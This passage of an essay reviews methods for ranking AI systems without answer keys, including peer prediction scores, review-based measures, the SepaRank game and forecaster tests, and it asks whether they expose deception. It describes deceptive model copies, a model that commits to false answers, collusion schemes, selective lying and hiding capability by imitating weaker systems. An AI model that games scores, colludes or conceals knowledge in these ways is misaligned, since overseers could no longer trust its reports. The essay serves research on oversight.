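The most extensive test covers the source-and-target method, which scores an answer by how much it helps a third model, the expert, predict other models' answers. Qiu and colleagues combined several existing tests into a set of 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and common knowledge. They rewrote the multiple-choice questions so that models had to write an answer and their reasoning, usually in 300 to 1,000 words. The reasoning largely determines the score because it makes up most of each answer.

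The participants were three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The expert was Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion. Scores tended to rise with the size of the Llama, so an expert can put models in the expected order even when one of them is about 58 times its size.

To compare scores with accuracy, Qiu and colleagues treated each model's results in each domain as one data point.

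| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| All domains | 0.50 |
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

On general knowledge questions, models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. This may be because a popular misconception helps predict other models' answers, as "Florida" would on the question about Africa. Qiu and colleagues found that the method works better on reasoning than on recall.

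These correlations reflect differences between domains as well as between models, so they could arise partly because answers in easy domains are more predictable. A second analysis avoids this by comparing pairs of models within the same domain. The gap between two models' scores was still positively correlated with the gap between their accuracies.

The appendices contain a less favourable result. Qiu and colleagues tested four smaller participant models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and correlated each answer's score with whether the answer was correct. They did the same for the usual alternative, in which a judge model grades each answer directly.

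| Parameters of the expert or judge | Source-and-target score | Direct grade |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous variable with one that is only right or wrong. That explains little of the shortfall, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.80. It also can't make a positive correlation negative. The method seems to give some information about a model's average accuracy in a subject but very little about whether a particular answer is right.

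### Honest and deceptive answers

The next experiments ranked participants by honesty. Each used several copies of a single model, so that all the participants had the same ability. Some copies were told to answer honestly and others to deceive. The model was Llama 3.1 8B or one of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

Scores distinguished honest from deceptive answers better when the participants were much larger than the expert, and still did so when the participants were over 100 times its size. Direct grading was less accurate than guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

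Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert relies on the answers it reads. An expert as able as the participants can often work out the answer itself, so reading someone else's barely changes its predictions. A much weaker expert has to rely on what it reads, so an honest answer improves its predictions a lot and a deceptive one makes them much worse, which widens the gap between the two scores.

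Another table in the appendices makes the pattern look less regular. For 36 pairings of an expert with a participant, it gives the share of questions on which the honest copy outscored the deceptive one. The share was clearly above half in 34 pairings. The highest, 81%, came from an expert with 7 billion parameters and participants with 1.5 billion, and the lowest, 44%, from an expert with 3 billion and participants with 7 billion. Averaged over all the participants, the best expert was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (74%) and the worst was a Qwen model with 3 billion (58%). The smallest expert, with 360 million, reached 70%, so size alone is evidently a poor way to choose an expert.

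Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. This still requires some ground truth, and it assumes that the best expert on those questions is also the best on the others.

The method could also simply be rewarding answers that resemble the majority's. To check, Qiu and colleagues used equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three model families, and the advantage of weak experts remained. It also remained with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human ratings, without any instruction to deceive.

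However, the method can fail when at least half of the systems are deceptive. In a test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter model as the expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

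Even with three deceivers and the small expert, a deceptive copy would on the whole have raised its score by switching to honesty while the others stayed the same. This is the kind of incentive the theorems guarantee, and it is useful for training models. But an overseer who wants to know which of four answers to believe needs the honest answer to score highest.

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores for training. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. Llama regained most of its lost accuracy, though the expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth of Llama's size. Training on a judge's grades worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

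The answers in those pairs came from four copies of Llama, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so most answers were honest. The model could also answer many of the questions correctly before it learned to deceive. The same training had little effect on a Llama that had not been trained to deceive, so the experiment shows that the scores can restore honesty but gives no evidence that they can add knowledge.

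### Reviews with missing sentences

Only one of these experiments compares sources when we know in advance which one dominates. To test GEM, which estimates how much one written answer helps predict another, Xu and colleagues deleted every other sentence from human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2023. The shortened reviews are a garbling of the originals, so the originals dominate them.

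The table shows how this and other changes affected the average score, in standard deviations. GEM-S is the variant that gives no credit for information in the paper's abstract, and the last column shows the results when GPT-4o grades each review directly.

| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Deleted sentences filled in by GPT-4o | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
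| Replaced by a review of the abstract alone | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Reworded by Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Meaningless sentences added | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

GEM and GEM-S detected the missing sentences, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o detected them much more strongly, but it also gave higher scores to padded reviews and to reviews by a model that had read only the abstract.

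A drop of 0.4 standard deviations is small for any single review. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen shortened review would outscore a randomly chosen original about 39% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theory, which is about averages over many papers, but an overseer with one review from each system would learn little.

Dominance is less certain in the second row, because filling in the gaps counts as garbling only if GPT-4o used nothing it already knew about the papers, which had been public for some time.

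Xu and colleagues also compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 reviews that students wrote of each other's project proposals. The rank correlation was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o's direct grading. Direct grading therefore agreed slightly better with the instructor on these reviews, which nobody had tampered with.

A final test ranked language models by the reviews they wrote of the ICLR papers. Within families such as Llama 3 and Claude, larger models tended to score higher, and newer versions tended to beat older ones of similar size. Using a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion to calculate the scores barely changed the ranking (the correlation was 0.93).

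Where human reviewers ranked depended on what counted as information. Several large models beat them on GEM and GEM-S. When the researchers also removed credit for strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated themselves, the human reviewers came first. Xu and colleagues suggest that models thoroughly repeat what authors say about their own work, while people leave much of it out. The choice of reviewer would therefore depend on whether someone wants a summary or criticism.

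These tests used human reviews as references. Xu and colleagues warn that GPT-4o might unfairly get the top score if it had written every reference.

### Summaries, translations and attempts to cheat

Robertson and Koyejo tested their total variation measure on different strategies used by one model, instead of on different models. They prompted GPT-4o mini to do each task in about 30 ways. Some prompts asked for faithful work in various styles, and others asked for distortion or minimal effort. The tasks came from ten datasets: two of translations, seven of summaries and one of peer reviews.

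On every dataset, good-faith strategies scored higher on average than the others, by 1.8 to 7.2 standard deviations. When the same model graded answers directly without seeing the source text, the gap exceeded half a standard deviation on only four datasets, and on three the good-faith strategies scored lower on average than the others.

Direct grading improved greatly when the judge could read the source, and on two datasets it beat total variation. Robertson and Koyejo repeated part of the test on those two datasets with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and direct grading won again, by 4.7 to 1.9 and by 9.7 to 6.7. A capable judge that can read the source may not need a measure of shared information, but in the drug example no document contains the answer.

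Another test measured how often two faithful answers scored higher together than a faithful answer paired with a bad one, where chance would be 50%. The faithful pair scored higher 70% to 77% of the time on translations and summaries, but 54% of the time on peer reviews. The method thus did best when the task was to restate a text and barely beat chance when the task was to judge one, although an overseer usually wants judgment from a more knowledgeable system.

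Robertson and Koyejo then altered summaries of Reddit posts in four ways, such as changing the case of every fifth letter or inserting short codes. The total variation measure had been right 77% of the time, and this fell to between 71% and 76%, depending on the alteration. Direct grading with the source went from 66% to between 54% and 67%. But all four alterations raised the raw total variation scores, so an agent could still use them to inflate its score. The researchers did not test an agent that deliberately fills its answer with details another answer is likely to contain.

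The number of comparisons required is a further obstacle. Comparing every pair of 30 strategies in both directions takes 870 comparisons for each text, and *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* notes that the number grows with the square of the number of systems.

### Votes among three models

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method that uses agreement more simply. It compares three models at a time. Each model rates as worse whichever of the other two gives answers less like its own. A model that both others rate as worse drops out, and another takes its place. A slower version goes through every possible trio and gives more weight to models that have done well so far.

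In the running example, with unrelated errors, A agrees with B on 74% of questions and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 62%. A and B therefore both vote against C, which correctly drops out. But if C copies B's answers and flips 10% of them, as in the earlier example, B and C agree on 90% of questions, while A agrees with B on 74% and with C on 69%. B and C then both vote against A, so the best of the three drops out.

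Dhurandhar and colleagues prove a condition that rules this out. If A is right on 90% of questions and B on 80%, they must both be right on at least 70%, so they agree at least that often. If models never give the same wrong answer, C can agree with either of them only when it is right, so it loses both votes whenever its accuracy is below 70%. If two models may share wrong answers on a fraction m of the questions, the threshold drops to 70% minus m. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since C in the running example has an accuracy of exactly 70% and still loses.

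One test of the method used 40 models' summaries of 3,000 articles from each of two news collections. The score measured how closely a ranking matched the true order, with extra weight on the top of the list and 1 for a perfect match. The method scored 0.87 to 0.89. An alternative that compared every summary with the phrases most common among all the models scored 0.79 to 0.81.

The "true" order came from counting how many pairs of consecutive words each summary shared with a reference summary. The models' votes used the same kind of count. The result therefore shows that the models' wording can substitute for the reference's wording, but not that the method finds the most accurate summaries.

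In simulated multiple-choice tests, the method did very poorly when there were few possible answers. A weak model that wrongly says "no" will rank other models that say "no" above those that say "yes", and on a yes/no question all the models that are wrong give the same answer. Dhurandhar and colleagues recommend the method for longer answers, where there are more ways to be wrong. This is less reassuring than it was in 2024, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

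Models can also be ranked without comparing their answers. In *Ranked from Within*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) did this for 47 models that answer questions about images, using how much probability each model gave to the words it produced. The rank correlation with true performance was as high as 0.92. They also found that a model's rank on one set of questions can be a poor guide to its rank on another, which is a problem for an overseer who relies on practice questions.

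Confidence worked well here, but the method doesn't check whether it is justified. A developer could raise a model's rank by training it to be more certain of everything.

### Models that write each other's exams

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, have the models write the questions. In their game, SepaRank, one model asks a yes/no question and secretly commits to an answer. The other models then state the probability that it committed to each answer. They score higher the closer their probabilities are to the committed answer, whether or not that answer is true. The asking model scores higher the further apart the others' probabilities are.

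This discourages questions that depend on private information. If a model asks whether it is thinking of an even number, sensible opponents will all say 50%, so their forecasts don't differ and the question earns nothing.

Eleven models from five companies played ten games of 20 rounds in each of two versions. They wrote questions in ordinary language in one version, and in the other wrote short computer programs and asked for the output, so the researchers could check whether the committed answer was true. The two versions produced similar rankings, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 at the top and GPT-4o mini last. SepaRank's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though with only 11 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.78 to 0.98. Correlations with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.61 to 0.95.

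Models committed to the program's true output 87% of the time, but false commitments scored 2.4 times as much as honest ones. This may be because false commitments separate opponents that run the program from opponents that suspect a trick. GPT-5.5 was both the highest-scoring model and the least honest. Claude Opus 4.8 placed lower than expected, and 97.5% of its commitments were honest. It also explained most of its programs in comments, which made them easier to answer. A high rank in SepaRank is therefore evidence of ability, but an overseer shouldn't treat it as a reason to believe the model's statements.

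Opponents have to predict the author's commitment, so half of the game is a form of mutual prediction. In a variant that let models see who had written each question, one author kept asking whether the current year was 2025, once asked whether it was 2026, and committed to yes every time. Kimi K2.7 predicted yes with certainty, reasoning that this author committed to yes on such questions whatever the truth was. But SepaRank adds skill at predicting the author to skill at dividing opponents, and it never compares how well two models predict each other on the same question.

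### The missing comparison

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have asked two language models to predict each other's answers, ranked them by the results, and checked the ranking against accuracy, though several come close.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour and each other's. A stronger Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did, which is consistent with the idea that more able models predict better. In another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the models had an advantage at predicting themselves on one of the tasks. The study compared different predictors of the same model, which is fairer than mutual prediction, but it did not use the results to rank the models.

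In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), each of five models predicted whether its own answers and those of the other four were correct. The results therefore include, for any two models, each one's predictions about the other. But scoring these predictions requires an answer key, because the models predicted whether an answer was correct rather than what the answer was.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 read records of other models' past behaviour and predicted what they would do on new tests. Its predictions correlated at 0.28 with the models' actual behaviour, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions from the same records. The other models did not try to predict Claude.

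The missing experiment would need few resources. Researchers could take pairs of models with known accuracy, have each model answer questions and predict the other's answers, and count how often the pairwise rule of Qiu and colleagues picks the more accurate model. The pairs should include models that differ in how varied their answers are, and models from the same family, because the rule is most likely to fail on these.

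Nobody has used these tests to measure Blackwell dominance either, apart from the shortened reviews, where it holds by construction, though the researchers usually had the data to do so. On multiple-choice questions with hidden answers, for example, they could have estimated each model's table and calculated the deficiencies. Showing that a ranking agrees with accuracy doesn't establish dominance, because a model can be more accurate than another without dominating it, as X is more accurate than Y but doesn't dominate it.

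Most of the models are also far behind those in use in December 2026. Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all date from 2024. The 405-billion-parameter Llama was used only in the test of accuracy and size, and the largest model instructed to deceive was Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. SepaRank used much newer models, but ran them with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. The finding that weak experts can expose deception therefore comes from models that deceive poorly by current standards. A stronger model might predict what the expert expects to read and write its false answers to match.

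## What an overseer could infer about systems that know more

Suppose the drug company's overseer has a ranking that puts A above B, and the ranking is correct. The overseer, who knows less than either system, might draw any of three conclusions from it:

- A has more information about the question than B.
- A's answer is more likely to be right than B's.
- A reports what it believes.

Blackwell's order supports the conclusion about information. It supports the conclusion about accuracy only on average, and only if A uses its information well and reports honestly. On a particular question, the other systems' answers may matter too. Suppose A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If B disagrees with A, A is right 69% of the time. If B and C both disagree with A, A is right only 49% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 is slightly less than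 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The overseer should then narrowly prefer the answer B and C give, even though each knows less than A.

Blackwell's order does not support the conclusion about honesty, because even a perfect ranking by information would not reveal whether A was honest. Qiu and colleagues call an agent honest if it reports its personal answer unchanged. If A reversed every answer, it would be right 10% of the time, but its place in the order would not change, since anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it.

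Occasional lies are harder to notice. If A reverses its answer only on the 1% of questions most relevant to its goals, which might include whether a compound is safe, its agreement with C falls from 66% to 65.7%, still well above B's 62%. Even someone who knew A's honest agreement rate exactly would need about 88,000 questions for that drop to reach two standard errors.

### Attempts to make honesty pay

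An overseer who can't detect lies might still be able to remove the incentive to lie. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues first consider rewarding agents for predicting each other well and for being hard to predict. The coin-tossing strategy described earlier defeats this scheme, because an agent makes two reports and can be honest in only one of them.

Their next attempt, which led to the source-and-target method, merges the two reports. Alice and Bob give only their answers, and Carol, a trustworthy interpreter, acts as the expert who turns those answers into predictions. If Alice and Bob both know something that Carol doesn't, Alice gains by revealing it. The slides list three problems with this approach.

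Carol has to be honest, reason ideally and start from the same probabilities as Alice and Bob. A human overseer can't reason as well as Alice and Bob do, and another powerful AI might not be honest. The proposed remedy is to reward an AI Carol for accurate predictions. Qiu and colleagues did not use this reward in their experiments and relied instead on evidence that weak models tend not to deceive.

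Another problem is that Alice has no reason to report something if she knows it is unrelated to anything Bob or Carol knows. In the eight-state example, if every other agent reports only the half, A gains nothing by reporting the exact state. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, so that Alice can never be sure she is the only one who knows something. But this helps less the more a system knows that others don't, and such knowledge is the main reason to consult it.

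The last problem is that Alice, Bob and Carol might collude. The remedy is again to use a large and diverse group, which the slides compare to how blockchains cope with dishonest participants. But blockchains tolerate only a limited share of dishonest participants, and a thousand copies of one model might all cheat together. Qiu and colleagues also propose adding people to the group, partly to make collusion harder.

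The slides describe the remedies for private knowledge and collusion as "more like heuristics than robust solutions" and ask the audience for better ones.

### What incentive compatibility covers

The two theorems of Qiu and colleagues guarantee *incentive compatibility*. The guarantee covers only the case where one agent reports dishonestly while everyone else is honest, and they say their theorems don't address collusion.

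Collusion could raise the agents' scores. Suppose A, B and C secretly agree to answer yes whenever a question has an even number of words. An expert that has seen them always agree, but hasn't noticed the rule, gives each answer a probability of about 50% before seeing another agent's answer and nearly 100% afterwards. Each agent then scores about 2 bits per question, even though their answers are right only half the time. With honest answers, A would score only 0.248 bits. If the expert works out the rule, it can predict every answer without seeing another agent's, and all three agents score zero.

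This doesn't contradict the result that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty, because the theorem assumes that each agent's report depends only on its own answer. That assumption also excludes a way for one agent to raise its score alone. Suppose A knows what B will answer. If A reports B's answer instead of its own, and the expert still trusts A, A scores 0.57 bits with B as the target instead of 0.173. It loses a little with C as the target, but its total rises from 0.25 bits to 0.60. In mutual prediction, the more knowledgeable system is expected to know what others believe, so it may score highest by repeating their beliefs.

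### When the overseer sees only some outcomes

A company could instead judge its advisers by results, but it sees results only for the advice it follows. If it rejects a compound, it never learns whether the compound was safe. Babichenko (2026) asks in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* whether an outside observer can still tell which of two agents is better informed.

In the model, a decision-maker and an adviser each pick one of several options, round after round. The observer sees both choices but only the payoff from the decision-maker's choice. One of the two agents knows everything the other knows, plus something that would let it choose better. This relation is called refinement. It is a stronger condition than Blackwell dominance, so the model doesn't cover A and B when their errors are unrelated.

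If both agents simply choose what they think best, the observer may be unable to tell them apart. One of Babichenko's examples translates easily to the drug company. A decides, B advises, and approval is worthwhile if a compound is more than 50% likely to be safe. There are three equally common kinds of compound:

| Kind | A decides | B advises | Share safe if B knows more | Share safe if A knows more |
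|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | reject | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | reject | approve | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | approve | approve | 80% | 80% |

If B knows more, it can distinguish kinds 1 and 2, which look the same to A. If A knows more, it can distinguish kinds 2 and 3, which look the same to B. The company has identical records in both cases, showing that half of the rejections went against B's advice and that 80% of the approved compounds were safe. Whether B was right to object depends on how safe kind 2 is, which nobody ever finds out.

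Babichenko then supposes that the agents care only about which of them the observer picks as better informed. The observer can then identify the better-informed agent if the two choose simultaneously. The proof uses a *scoring test*, which assigns a number to each round and picks an agent according to the long-run average. All payoffs are positive, and with two options the score is the decision-maker's payoff if the two choices match and minus that payoff if they differ. The observer picks the decision-maker if the average is zero or more, and the adviser if it is negative.

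Suppose one option is worth 3 and the other 1, and both agents know which is which. If the decision-maker randomly picks the better option with probability 1/4, the average is zero whatever the adviser does. No other mix guarantees this. A decision-maker who knows everything the adviser knows can therefore always keep the average at zero and win. But if either option is equally likely to be better and only the adviser knows which one is, the decision-maker can't choose the right mix, and the adviser can force the average down to −1 or lower.

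The test leads the decision-maker to take the better option only a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 1.5 instead of 3. If the options were worth 9 and 1, the decision-maker would take the better one a tenth of the time and average 1.8 instead of 9. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed agent can guarantee more than half of the payoff from good decisions, which is no more than tossing a coin would guarantee. An observer who accepts a small chance of picking the wrong agent can avoid most of this loss with a more complicated test, which uses only occasional rounds for identification and rewards good decisions in the rest.

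If one agent sees the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test works in general. A test does exist for the drug company, because rejecting a compound has a known payoff, but only if the adviser goes first. If the decision-maker goes first, an adviser who knows that a rejection was a mistake can't prove it. So the company should record B's recommendation before A decides.

The observer could learn more from forecasts. Babichenko points out that the observer could ask both agents to predict the payoff of whichever option the decision-maker takes, then compare their squared errors, which would be lower for the better-informed agent. Letting the agents take turns as decision-maker would also work.

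### When outcomes arrive

Even an overseer who sees every outcome can find it hard to expose a forecaster who knows nothing. *On Comparison Of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) recounts Sandroni's proof that such a forecaster can, by randomising forecasts, pass any test that a true expert never fails.

Comparing two experts is easier. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show that if one expert knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision, within a fixed number of forecasts. Kavaler and Smorodinsky point out that the test may fail, but only if the two experts' forecasts are close, in which case the choice between them matters less.

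Kavaler and Smorodinsky's test uses the *likelihood ratio*. It multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred, then compares the two products. They prove that this is essentially the only test that treats both forecasters alike, never ranks a forecaster above one who gives the true probabilities, and meets a mild condition that stops it from always being inconclusive. The test must still be inconclusive sometimes. For example, if two forecasters disagree about ten uncertain events and agree about everything afterwards, later evidence can't settle which was better.

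The better of two forecasters may still be a poor one. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives an example in which it rains on half of all days, one forecaster always gives rain a 60% chance, and the other always gives it 10%. After ten days, five of them rainy, the likelihood ratio favours the 60% forecaster by about 135 to 1, although both are wrong.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a stricter test, which checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others predicted. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass. But in the running example, A would fail even though it dominates B, because when A is 90% sure, its answer is right 97% of the time if B agrees and 69% if B disagrees. A forecaster therefore passes only if the others' predictions add nothing to its own, and there may be no such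 forecaster among several AI systems.

These tests need many outcomes, but the drug company may have to wait twenty years for one. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019) proposes a contract that only informed experts would accept, even if the tester will see just one outcome. The contract relies on each expert being unsure how much the others know. Comparing experts can also change what they reveal. In *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023) find that two experts competing for reputation can both be expected to share all their private information if they start with equal reputations. The title suggests that an expert who starts with a better reputation may have reason to make the comparison less informative.

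### Combining the systems instead of choosing one

An overseer who can't decide which system to believe might let the systems vote or debate. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen et al., 2026) proves that neither method can produce a result more informative than the systems' pooled information. Votes and arguments depend only on what the systems know, so the outcome is a garbling of their combined signals. Anything a system looks up during a debate adds to the pool.

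The running example shows how much a vote can discard. If errors are unrelated, the majority of A, B and C is right 90.2% of the time, which is hardly better than A alone. Someone who also knew how each of them voted could be much more discriminating:

| Majority | How often | Chance it is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 99% |
| A and B | 23% | 94% |
| A and C | 15% | 84% |
| B and C | 11% | 51% |

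With the original drug payoffs, approval requires 75% confidence. Following the majority is worth 0.304, and following A alone is worth 0.300. Using the full pattern of votes is worth 0.357, because the company can reject a compound that only B and C favour.

Zhang and colleagues approximate the pooled information by multiplying the agents' probabilities. This method beat voting and debate on six sets of multiple-choice questions. It is exact only if the agents' information is unrelated once the state is fixed, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes overconfident otherwise. Suppose again that C copies B's answers but flips 10% of them, and that B and C both disagree with A. Multiplying gives B and C's answer a probability of 56% instead of the correct 31%, because it counts B's evidence almost twice.

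The bound also assumes ideal reasoners, so a debate could still help an overseer with limited time or skill, just as being told the primes can help the outsider in the factoring example.

### What a test cannot rule out

A system may also know more than it shows. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops a theory of evaluation from the principle that evaluators can judge only differences they can perceive. If a system can't distinguish two cases that the evaluator can, it must respond to both in the same way, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. But a system can make finer distinctions than the evaluator and behave as though it doesn't. Passing a test therefore puts only a lower bound on what a system can tell apart.

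The overseer also can't conclude that a low-ranked system lacks knowledge, because A could flip 12.5% of its answers and look exactly as accurate as B. Another evaluator helps only if it can distinguish some cases that the existing ones can't.

Mahran stresses that distinguishing cases is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A program that copies its input distinguishes every input from the others, but may be unable to do anything useful with them. The theory also doesn't establish whether a system can work out how to imitate a weaker one. The earlier studies found that present models have trouble imitating weaker students, so concealment may be imperfect in practice. But an imperfect imitation shows only that a system differs from the one it is imitating, and it may still look like some other honest system.

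### Checking a ranking beyond known answers

Every test of whether these rankings track accuracy has used questions with known answers. A method could pass such tests and still fail on the questions an overseer can't check. The models may have learned the known answers from the same textbooks, but on harder questions they may share only a misconception. A system might also recognise which questions people can check and answer only those honestly.

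Some answers are easy to check once someone has found them. The outsider can't factor a 2,048-bit number but can check two proposed prime factors by multiplying them. An overseer can use such questions to test systems on problems the overseer can't solve, though the drug question isn't one of them.

Other answers can be checked later. The company could ask both systems to forecast the results of the first year's liver tests, record its ranking before those results arrive, and then compare the forecasts by their likelihood ratio. This would show whether the ranking worked on questions that nobody could answer at the time. It would be weaker evidence about year twenty, since a system that predicts early reactions well might still be bad at predicting damage that develops slowly.

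To keep the systems from treating checkable questions differently, the overseer could collect all the answers before choosing at random which ones to investigate. If A lies on 1% of questions, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one lie. But A also makes honest mistakes on about 10% of questions, so the overseer would expect to find about 30 honest mistakes and only three lies, and marking the answers wouldn't distinguish the lies from the mistakes.

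The remaining checks need no correct answers, because the researchers create the difference that the method has to detect. Xu and colleagues deleted sentences from reviews, and Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to deceive. An overseer could do the same with the drug question by giving one copy of a system the full file on the compound and another only half the pages. The first copy would have all of the second's information and more, whether or not the compound is safe. If a method often ranked the second copy higher on questions like this one, the overseer would know not to trust it. Success would be less conclusive, because a method that detects missing pages may still miss a difference in reasoning, and one that detects lies told on instruction may miss lies a system tells without being instructed to.
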